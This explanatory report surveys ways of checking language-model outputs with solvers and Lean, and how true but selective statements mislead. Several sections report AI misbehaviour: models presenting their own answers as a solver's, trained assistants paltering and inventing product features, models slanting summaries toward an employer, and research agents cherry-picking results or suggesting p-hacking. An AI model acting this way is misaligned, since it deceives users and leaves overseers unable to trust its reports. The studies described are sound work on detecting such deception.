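Unlike most logic puzzles, contracts rarely state everything needed to reach a conclusion, so it is hard to tell an invented premise from a reasonable reading. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using ContractNLI, a set of questions about real non-disclosure agreements. Each question asks whether a statement follows from a clause, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

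The original labels reflect how a person would normally read the contract. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, counting a statement as following only if the clause entails it. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "neutral". They then added reworded versions of some examples, which brought the total to 610.

Five models answered by classifying the English directly or by translating it into logic and classifying the resulting formulas themselves. Wang and colleagues also ran the translations through a solver. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 48%.

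| Model | Model reads the English | Model reads the formulas | Solver | No usable program for the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The solver scored lower than the model reading the same formulas in all five cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unstated assumptions, which the models supply and the solver doesn't. The pattern of errors supports this explanation. When the models read English, they answered that a statement followed when the right answer was "neutral" in 12–30% of all examples, and with the solver this fell to 1–13%. The opposite error, answering "neutral" when the statement did follow, rose from 1–10% to 5–27%. Since the labels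 were strict, a model reading the formulas probably gained most over the solver where the translation had lost a connection that the contract supports and the model could guess it from the names in the formulas.

But strictness is only part of the explanation, because many of the solver's failures were programs that didn't work. Leaving those out raises DeepSeek's score from 45% to about 59%. The figures for Claude are also inconsistent. A separate breakdown of the solver's errors adds up to only 12% of examples, which would put the solver at 88%, ahead of the model.

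The models also misreported where their answers came from. Wang and colleagues asked them to classify the formulas by running the solver, but the models often presented an answer as the solver's when the real solver gave a different one. The rate of these mismatches ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when unusable programs are excluded. An application should therefore run the solver itself and never rely on a model's account of the result.

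Whether "neutral" is the better answer depends on what is missing. One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The claim that he may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement is strictly "neutral", because the agreement may not state the purpose. That label is useful to a lawyer, who can then check whether it does. Another clause covers all information regardless of the form in which it was disclosed. The claim that this includes information conveyed verbally is also strictly "neutral", but few lawyers would doubt it, and users would soon learn to ignore a system that raised every such point.

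The stricter answer is better when the missing assumption could easily be false and a wrong "yes" would have serious consequences, but only if the system also identifies that assumption. Wang and colleagues propose that a solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the answer, and that a lawyer accept or reject them. This division of labour is sensible, but they haven't tested it. Some disagreement would remain anyway. Two annotators using the strict definitions agreed on only 81% of labels, and most of their disputes were about whether a statement followed or was neutral.

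### Test cases for a formula

Testing on examples can reveal mistakes in formulas, as it does in code. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) introduced semantic self-verification, in which a model translates each rule into a formula and also writes two concrete cases, one that the rule should allow and one that it should forbid. A solver then checks whether the formula allows the first and forbids the second.

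In one puzzle, Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. Suppose the model wrongly translates this as "there is *some* type of machine that they don't both repair." This formula fits the permitted case, in which Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, but it also fits the forbidden case, in which both repair televisions, as long as they don't both repair radios. The solver reports a failure because the formula should rule out the forbidden case, and the model tries again. The model is less likely to get the cases wrong because concrete cases are easier to write than general rules.

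Raza and Milic-Frayling tested the method with GPT-4. Their comparison is Logic-LM, which repairs a translation only when the solver returns an error message.

| Problems | Logic-LM, correct | Self-verification, correct | Pass rate | Correct among answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| law school admission test | 43.0% | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% |
| FOLIO | 78.9% | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% |
| putting objects in order | 87.6% | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% |
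| PrOntoQA (artificial puzzles) | 83.2% | 100% | 66.0% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 79.7% | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% |

Mistakes in the benchmarks explained the few passing answers that were marked wrong, so Raza and Milic-Frayling give the corrected figure as 100% on every test. However, only about 50 law school answers passed, and 50 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, at most 16.2% of answers passed on any test, and none passed on two of them. Those that passed were still right at least 94.8% of the time, which suggests that a weak translator makes the check less useful but not much less reliable.

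The wrong answers that passed with GPT-3.5 show how the method fails. In one, the model treated "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" as the same claim, and no test case described Gary as one but not the other. In another, it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the test case. Two more included rules that weren't in the puzzle.

The carrier's clause about express parcels could fail in the same way as the one about Gary. If the model has dropped the exception for the islands, it will probably test the rule with a parcel that takes two days and another that takes four, and the shortened rule handles both as expected. Only a test with an island address would expose the mistake, and the model may well leave the islands out of its tests too.

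### Comparing translations

Another remedy is to compare several translations of the same text, as AWS's checks do, but this misses any mistake the translations share. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program must find the last place where a list of numbers goes down, or return −1 if it never does. Of 30 translations by Qwen3.6-Flash, five were correct, but eight shared an error that allowed −1 as an answer for every list, so a vote would have chosen the wrong translation.

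Dai and colleagues therefore have the model write each specification in two purpose-built languages that express the same meaning with different structures, and accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Across two sets of programming tasks and three model settings, 50–81% of the accepted specifications were correct, compared with 28–70% when the most common version was chosen by vote. The method accepted a specification for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, whereas voting did so for 73% and 49%. This caution was mostly justified, because the models' first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of tasks. The models were small, and larger ones would presumably do better. Using two languages did not eliminate shared mistakes, since on the easier tasks two wrong versions matched 22% of the time across languages and 25% of the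 time within one.

A round-trip comparison takes less effort. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model turn a Texas traffic or wildlife rule into a formula, turn the formula back into English, and turn that English into a second formula. A solver then compared the two formulas. They matched for 45–67% of rules at first, and for 79–86% after the same model had diagnosed and repaired the faulty step.

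The basic weakness of this check is that the solver never compares anything with the original rule. If the translation back into English and the second formalisation were perfect, every first formula would pass, right or wrong. For example, if the first formula dropped the exception for the islands, the English version would lack it too, and so would the second formula. The check is still somewhat informative, probably because rules that are hard to translate come out differently each time. A separate language model was 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to find the two English texts unrelated or contradictory when the formulas didn't match as when they did. One of the researchers also judged 25 translations without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed.

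It makes more sense to compare the English version of the formula with the original text. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) does this with two models. The first describes the formula in English without having seen the requirement, so it can't just repeat what the formula was supposed to mean. The second compares this description with the requirement. For example, a specification for sorting a list might demand only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it, and the first model's description would show that nothing requires the output to contain the original items. Ordinary verification doesn't catch such mismatches. All 182 of the mismatched examples in Dafny passed Dafny's own checks.

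Across four formal languages, claimcheck scored 88–93%, where the score is the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful formulas it judged correctly. A model that saw both texts in a single request scored 80–84%, or 83–89% when the prompt also listed harmless rewordings and typical errors. In a variant where the judge also saw the formula, the gain over the prompt with this list almost disappeared with the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Splitting the check into two requests is therefore most useful for weaker models, and may soon not be worth the extra request.

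*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's translations without using a language model. A program derives the possible readings of each sentence from a hand-written grammar of English, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. For example, "Every student read a book" may or may not mean that they all read the same book, and the check accepts a formula for either reading. On three sets of artificial puzzles, every answer based entirely on approved translations was correct. But the system can't answer a puzzle if even one sentence lacks an approved translation, so it correctly answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions.

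The grammar also allows readings that hardly anyone intends, such as taking "some parcel is not late" to mean that no parcel is late. It doesn't generally recognise synonyms, and somebody has to set up translation rules for each subject. It would probably reject or give up on most contracts, but it suits short, regular sentences like those in a staff handbook.

### Asking a person

As a last resort, a person can check the formulas by reading them. *STL* (2023) describes an experiment in which 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, judged whether formal specifications would keep a simulated player safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. They tended to approve the specifications, so they judged valid ones more accurately than invalid ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were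 especially prone to overconfidence.

This is a poor result for any system that relies on an expert to approve its premises, since the review is meant to catch bad ones. People would probably do better with concrete questions. An employee of the carrier may not notice the error in E → a ≤ s + 2, but she can easily say whether an express parcel that leaves for an island on 3 March might arrive on the 7th. Test cases and the short lists of assumptions that Wang and colleagues propose would supply questions like this.

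As with Parseltongue's tagged answers, the check covers the formula but not the English sentence the reader sees. A model could turn a ≤ 5 into "your parcel will arrive on 5 March", which changes a deadline into an exact date. It's safest to show the checked result directly, as a formula or in a fixed sentence that ordinary software fills in.

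## What use outside the laboratory shows

People already run formal checks on research mathematics, company rules and ordinary software. Mathematics has the best public record, because anyone with a large enough computer can download a proof and rerun the checker. The best-known figure for company rules comes from the business that sells the checks.

### One wrong sign in 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard estimates in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of them came with Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure as about 42%, which is a percentage of main results rather than manuscripts.

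OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after it released 722. The error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code.

The three failures among the unchecked manuscripts, with none among the checked ones, are weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. They amount to a single error, and since about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, an error placed at random would probably have landed among those. How Lean works is a better reason to trust the checked proofs. A step with the wrong sign normally doesn't compile, and if the mistake makes the theorem false, no rewriting will produce a proof.

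Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean code and thinks some of them contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University would have preferred OpenAI to announce the Lean-verified manuscripts first, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

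### What to inspect once a proof compiles

Buzzard has four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a theorem. A good case to try them on is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Many results about prime numbers depend on it. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the help of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The answers below come from Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*.

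| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem in English? | Yes. It uses a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file. |
| Does the code prove exactly that statement? | Yes. A separate program, Comparator, confirmed it. |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Nothing suggests so. Every checker that people tried accepted it. |

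The first question most needs a person to answer it. Buzzard gives an example in which a programmer writes that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A statement that is accidentally too weak is worse than one that is accidentally false, which does little harm because nobody can prove it. Suppose the programmer had required positive numbers but written n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3. Lean would then accept Fermat's seventeenth-century argument for that one case, and the file might still be called "FermatsLastTheorem".

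How much a person has to read depends on the statement and hardly at all on the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, it's one line and the library definitions behind it. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries, is much harder to inspect. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of it, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that a model wrote. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the important definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against many mistakes, because a wrong entry would usually leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. But the proof wouldn't reveal an entry so broad that it included groups that don't belong.

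Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the conjecture, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" in a list of results could easily assume it had.

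Compiling can also be a practical obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Code can also compile without proving what it should. A file can add an axiom, or contain the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recommends looking for anything beyond the three standard ones. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) uses a more thorough method, which is to keep the theorem statements in a separate folder and have a program compare the finished proof with them. The two-stage experiment by Kim and colleagues lacked this safeguard.

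Bugs in Lean itself are a smaller but real worry. A small program called the kernel checks every proof, and in 2026 people using AI found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 such checkers and describes building another that is formally proved correct. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

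### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

Even if all four answers are good, they concern the theorem and the Lean proof, and the English paper may contain a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, which is true. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" based on the factorisation

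(x − 1)(x + 1)²

This factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A student who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that her own proof was right.

The English and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result also differ. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI proved in September 2026 that a solution can break down in finite time. One lemma in the English paper limits the size of a function using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it assumes more and is weaker. Elsewhere, Bastounis and colleagues found a different bound supported by a different argument.

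They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem is therefore secure, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to check its steps themselves.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical English is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like NP-completeness, this is a worst-case result. It rules out a program that always translates correctly, but it can't be used to estimate how often a good model will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

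An announcement can also fail to match the theorem it describes. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. The physicists whom OpenAI had entrusted with the proof later released its Lean code. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. If the objection is right, the announcement would be misleading even if the code were flawless. Lean cannot settle the dispute, because it is about what the theorem should be called.

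### Company rules and the seller's figure

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for its Automated Reasoning checks, which test answers against documents like the staff handbook. This is the company's own figure for the best case, and it's hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about sick leave and 20 of them are wrong. A program that approved every answer would be right 98% of the time without catching a single error. A buyer would learn more from knowing how many of the 20 wrong answers the checks catch and how many of the 980 correct ones they approve.

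Another reason for caution is that the figure may leave out text that the software returns as ambiguous. If it does, a customer who sets a higher confidence threshold could raise the reported accuracy while making the checks less useful. VeriCoT, which AWS researchers helped to develop, likewise left most answers unverified.

A figure from AWS's test documents may not hold for another company's handbook, because the result depends so much on how well the handbook's variables are described. A company could check by writing a few hundred questions with known answers, including some that depend on exceptions, and counting the system's mistakes. That would take an employee a few days and probably be more informative than any advertised percentage.

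### Small languages for software

A domain-specific language is a small programming language for one kind of job. SQL, which programmers use to query databases, is the best-known example. A shop could design such a language for its chatbot with only three commands: "hold", "resend" and "refund". Each would take a parcel number, and a refund could not exceed the price paid.

If the chatbot tried to send a customer a £500 voucher, the software would reject the command because the language has no word for vouchers. Sending a voucher is "inexpressible" in the strong sense, which is possible here because the chatbot can act only through these commands. If it can also write to the customer in English, it can still promise her a voucher. The language also allows commands with the wrong details, such as "refund parcel 12" when the customer's parcel was number 21.

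In at least one public success with real rules, French researchers used Catala, a small language for turning legislation into code, to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Mehta mentions the case in passing in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. But people translated the law, so the case is evidence for writing rules precisely, not for letting a language model write them.

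Programmers who build such languages for use with models can report which mistakes came up and whether the language was practical. Their experience can't show how much the language helped unless someone also gives the same model the same tasks in an ordinary programming language. The model might even do better in the ordinary language, because models are trained on an enormous amount of Python and no code in a newly invented language.

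### Why mathematics is the easy case

| | Mathematics in Lean | Company rules in AWS's checks | Small languages for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| How complete is the vocabulary? | large, with gaps that anyone can fill by defining new terms | limited to the variables in one policy | complete for one narrow job |
| Who writes the premises? | three standard axioms; people or models write the definitions | the company's documents and whatever the user says | the programmer and whoever enters the data |
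| What happens to a claim outside the vocabulary? | somebody has to define its terms first | the software lists it as untranslated, but it can still reach the user | the program doesn't run |

The row about premises matters most. A proof in Lean doesn't depend on outside records, such as an order date that a clerk may have typed wrong. If the theorem is stated correctly, the only remaining source of error is the checker. An answer about parental leave, however, depends on how long somebody has worked for the company, which a solver can't find out. Lean's success is therefore weak evidence that formal checks will work as well on staff handbooks, and even weaker evidence that they will on news reports.

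Mathematicians also have an advantage when a formal language lacks a word they need, because they can define new concepts exactly in terms of old ones. Nobody can do this for terms like "reasonable notice" or "serious illness". Axiom says its agents have turned the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work, into about 16 million lines of Lean, filling much of what one of its researchers calls a "black hole" in algebraic geometry.

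New vocabulary brings its own risk, since a bad definition affects every theorem later built on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but warn that doing it badly would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes mathematicians using AI to formalise their own papers, which may be the safest arrangement. The author of a theorem knows what she meant, so she is well placed to notice when the formal statement means something else. In a company, the closest equivalent is the person who wrote the leave policy, provided she is shown the rules in a form she can read.

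## Misleading with true and consistent statements

A writer can mislead readers without a single false sentence by choosing which truths to include. This is selective truth, and it can pass the grounding, consistency and entailment checks. It is possible because one more fact can make a well-supported conclusion about products or people very unlikely. Mathematical proofs don't have this problem, since a conclusion that follows logically from some premises still follows if someone adds more of them.

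### Five passes and five failures

Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone tests it. A safe product passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. The manufacturer runs ten tests, and the product passes five and fails five. A language model then writes a sales report that mentions only the five passes, each with a pointer to the laboratory's records.

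Every claim in the report has a source and no two claims conflict. A reader's odds that the product is safe start at 1 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which is the probability of a pass for a safe product divided by its probability for an unsafe one. A failure multiplies them by the corresponding ratio, 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

| Results the reader counts | Odds of safe to unsafe | Probability that the product is safe |
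|---|---|---|
| five passes | 1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9 to 1 | 18.9 / 19.9 ≈ 95% |
| five passes and five failures | 1.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.006 to 1 | 0.006 / 1.006 ≈ 0.6% |

The reader who reaches 95% does her arithmetic correctly, and a program could check every line of it, but she wrongly treats the five results as if someone had picked them without looking at the outcomes. If she knew that the manufacturer ran ten tests and always leaves out failures, she could infer from the same report that the other five had failed, and she would arrive at 0.6%. If she knew that the manufacturer keeps testing until it has five passes, she should stay at 50%, because an unsafe product would eventually produce the same report, after ten tests on average.

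So the same five true sentences can justify 95%, 50% or 0.6%, depending on how the manufacturer chose them. The consistent but false accounts counted earlier arose because nobody had recorded certain facts. Here the laboratory has recorded everything, but the reader sees only half of it.

### When silence gives the seller away

Economists have studied when readers can protect themselves from being misled in this way. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can withhold information but can't lie, because buyers can verify whatever they show. They found that, under certain conditions, sellers can't mislead buyers by withholding information.

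Suppose every used car has an official inspection score, and sellers with low scores hide them. Buyers will then value a car without a visible score as if it had the average hidden score. The seller with the best hidden score has a car worth more than that, so she shows her score. This lowers the average for the rest, and now the next-best seller gains by showing hers. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until everyone except perhaps the worst seller has disclosed.

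In the ten-test example, unravelling would mean that readers count every missing result as a failure, so the manufacturer would gain nothing by leaving failures out. But the argument depends on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful when a language model summarises documents its user hasn't read.

| Assumption | Seller of an inspected car | Model summarising documents |
|---|---|---|
| The reader knows that the writer has the evidence. | Every car has a score. | The user doesn't know whether the documents contain a warning. |
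| The reader can verify what the writer shows, and showing it is free. | The score is on an official certificate. | Quotations are easy to check, but each one makes the answer longer. |
| The reader knows what the writer wants. | Sellers want a high price. | The user rarely knows whether the model favours one answer. |
| The reader assumes the worst about whatever is missing. | Buyers treat a hidden score as a bad one. | Many users probably take a summary to be complete. |

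Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that bad news can stay hidden without the first assumption. Suppose only three sellers in four have had their cars inspected, and the others can't prove that they have no score. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, sellers who scored above 33⅓ will show their scores and the rest will keep quiet. A quarter of all sellers are silent because they have no score, and their cars are worth 50 on average. Another quarter are silent because they scored below 33⅓, and their cars are worth 16⅔ on average. Buyers therefore value a silent seller's car at 33⅓, the average of the two groups, and no seller can do better by changing her decision.

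A seller whose car scored 10 can therefore withhold the score and have the car valued at 33, because buyers can't distinguish this seller from those without a score. Sellers without a score lose out, because buyers value their cars at 33 instead of 50. Jung and Kwon, who extended Dye's model in 1988, showed that sellers disclose more as buyers become more certain that sellers have information. If 99% of the sellers in this example had a score, only those with scores below about 9 would withhold them.

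The user of a chatbot is in much the same position as Dye's buyers. If the chatbot doesn't mention an exception for the islands, the carrier's terms may not include one, or the chatbot may have left it out. The user may be worse off than the buyers, because they know which way a seller would like to mislead them. If she doesn't know which way an answer is biased, she can't tell which way to correct it.

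Real readers also tend to be less sceptical than the theory requires. In a laboratory game that Jin, Luca and Martin described in 2021, readers overestimated the numbers that senders withheld, so senders with low numbers often withheld them.

Language models seem to have the same weakness. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested five models as both senders and receivers in games about job applications, insurance claims and used cars. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts and took a small penalty for each one it stated. The receiver could verify a few claims and then had to estimate all the facts. In the larger games, senders left out between 50% and 77% of the facts, weighted by importance. At least three of the five receivers estimated the missing facts at roughly average values, as if their omission meant nothing. This was partly reasonable, since a sender might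 have left out a fact just to avoid the penalty.

One experiment by Mahmud and colleagues is a good guide to how a grounding check would affect a writer with a stake in the outcome. They had Grok 4.1 Fast send messages to GPT-5 mini under different rules. The sender invented and exaggerated much more when the receiver could verify nothing. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender almost never invented anything and mainly mentioned favourable facts. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate under this rule, so checking helped, but the sender kept trying to mislead it by choosing which facts to mention. The experiment tested only this pair of models.

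### People who palter

Psychologists call it paltering when someone actively uses true statements to give a false impression. For example, a customer might ask a dispatcher whether her parcel will be late. He palters if he replies that it left the warehouse on time, knowing that the van has since broken down.

In 2017 Todd Rogers and colleagues published two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering in negotiations. They found that it was common and that many negotiators preferred it to lying outright. Those who paltered tended to get a better deal than honest negotiators, but were more likely to end with no deal and to damage their reputations. When judging the same behaviour, people who had paltered pointed out that everything they had said was true, while the people they had misled cared about the false impression.

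A grounding check tests only whether statements have support, and palterers defend themselves by pointing out that theirs do. The people in these experiments also thought paltering was especially unethical in reply to a direct question, and most of what a chatbot writes is such a reply.

### Models that palter

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training on people's ratings affects paltering. They used two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, as shopping assistants. The assistant could see some or all of a product's features, but the shopper could see only the price. Some versions of the models had further training that rewarded them for satisfying the shopper immediately.

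This training made the assistants less truthful in every way Liang and colleagues measured. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, Llama 3 falsely claimed it was there 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% of the time afterwards. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent, and it also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each behavior reduced the value shoppers got from their purchases, with more negative numbers meaning more harm. The estimate for paltering went from −0.49 to −0.89, while the estimate for claims without evidence changed little, from −0.58 to −0.53.

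A program with access to the table of features could catch the false claims but not the paltering, which after training was the most harmful of the four behaviors studied.

The exact figures may be unreliable. A language model labelled the answers, and it usually agreed with the majority of human annotators, but the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The estimates of harm may also partly reflect the quality of the products, because an assistant has more reason to palter about a bad one. The experiment used old models and a deliberately short-sighted reward, so it shows what such training can do but gives little evidence about how often current assistants palter.

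Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested newer models without any special training. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone must decide something, such as whether to buy an insurance plan. Each scenario came with six facts, three in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once in the role of someone whose employer wanted a particular outcome, such as more enrolments. The models were never told to mislead anyone.

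The models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in those written with an employer's goal. But with an employer's goal, all twelve models put favourable facts earlier and chose wording that suited the employer, although for GPT-5.4 Mini the shift in order was small enough to be chance. On average, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points. In a neutral summary of one insurance plan, a model described $8,900, the most a family could pay in a year, as a high limit. When the goal was to increase enrolment, the limit became "just $8,900", and a rule that excluded most outside doctors became an "emergency safety net".

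To find out whether readers would notice, Giannouris and colleagues took the 25 pairs of summaries with the largest measured shifts and the 25 with the smallest, and had two people judge each pair without knowing which summary was which. The judges thought the employer's version gave too favourable an impression in 56% of judgements on the pairs with large shifts and 14% on the others. So the measure tracks something readers can see, but they often didn't find even the largest shifts misleading.

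The experiment gave the model only six short facts, so the model had little reason to leave any out. A model that has to summarize 200 pages in one page must omit nearly everything, and the experiment can't show how an employer's goal would affect which facts it keeps.

A formal language helps most with misleading wording. A formula such as maximum = 8,900 cannot include a slanted word like "just", and ordinary software can list the facts in a fixed order. The advantage disappears if a model then turns the formulas back into free English.

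### The reader who fills the gap

In the ten-test example, the reader goes wrong because evidence is missing. She can also go wrong by adding a step that the evidence doesn't support. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours from six news events. For each rumour, they assembled a feed of true posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as a fact, and asked fourteen models whether the feed supported it. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts described a café siege and gave a count of 13 people. A model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although no post stated that the people counted were hostages.

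If the model has to write "there are 13 hostages" as a conclusion, a solver checking entailment will find that it doesn't follow from a count of 13 people. This fails if the model adds the missing link as its own premise, which VeriCoT's search for premises would allow.

Hu and colleagues built a simpler check of this kind. A language model labels each post by whether it would establish the claim if accurate or only makes it plausible. If the feed strongly promotes the claim but no single post establishes it, a fixed rule triggers a warning to the agent, which may then answer "uncertain". The check increased four models' rate of correct decisions about 158 rumours and 80 true claims by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the feeds were rewritten with fictional ones.

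The improvement is less impressive than it looks. With the fictional names, where the models did best, they were right 68% to 77% of the time. An agent that rejected every claim would have been right about 66% of the time, because two-thirds of the claims were rumours. With the real names, the check found a post that established the claim in only 39% of the feeds about true claims, so it must have cast doubt on many true claims as well. The check also can't combine evidence from several posts. For example, two altitude readings a minute apart may together prove that a plane was falling fast, but neither does alone.

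### Agents that choose among their own results

It is much easier to mislead by selecting true statements when the writer also produces the evidence. An AI agent can analyse the same data in many defensible ways and report only the analysis that suits its user. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) concludes that such selective reporting is a greater danger in AI-assisted research than flawed analyses, because sound analyses of the same data may still support opposite conclusions.

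This already happens when companies compare two versions of a product on live customers. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that some employees asked an agent whether any seven-day period gave a statistically significant result, and that in a number of sessions the agent itself recommended such tricks, for example removing the readings from unfavourable days. A significant result found this way is a real number with a source, but it may be due to chance. If a change has no effect and someone tests 20 independent sets of readings at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

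*Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises a similar case that Owen described in 2026. Agents that were supposed to improve a machine-learning method ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Their own records show that they knew they were selecting results. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

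Agents don't always do this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents started with more appealing claims but gave them up in favour of negative results. Seven of the eleven people surveyed had expected cherry-picking. Two case studies can't show which behaviour is more typical, but they suggest that it depends on the task and the instructions.

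### Whether it counts as deception

Researchers disagree about whether true but misleading statements count as deception, so a measured rate of deception may be low only because nobody counted them. sci2sci, for example, places such statements outside Parseltongue's scope.

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing AI systems that Microsoft researchers published in August, counts misleading statements as failures. An auditor first specifies a reference basis, the set of facts and documents that the audit treats as true. An answer fails if it gives a materially false impression relative to that basis, whatever the system intended, but not if it is merely incomplete. In the paper's example, a system writes that a plan is approved when the documents make approval conditional on a safety review. The sales report with five passes would also fail if the reference basis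 contained the five failures.

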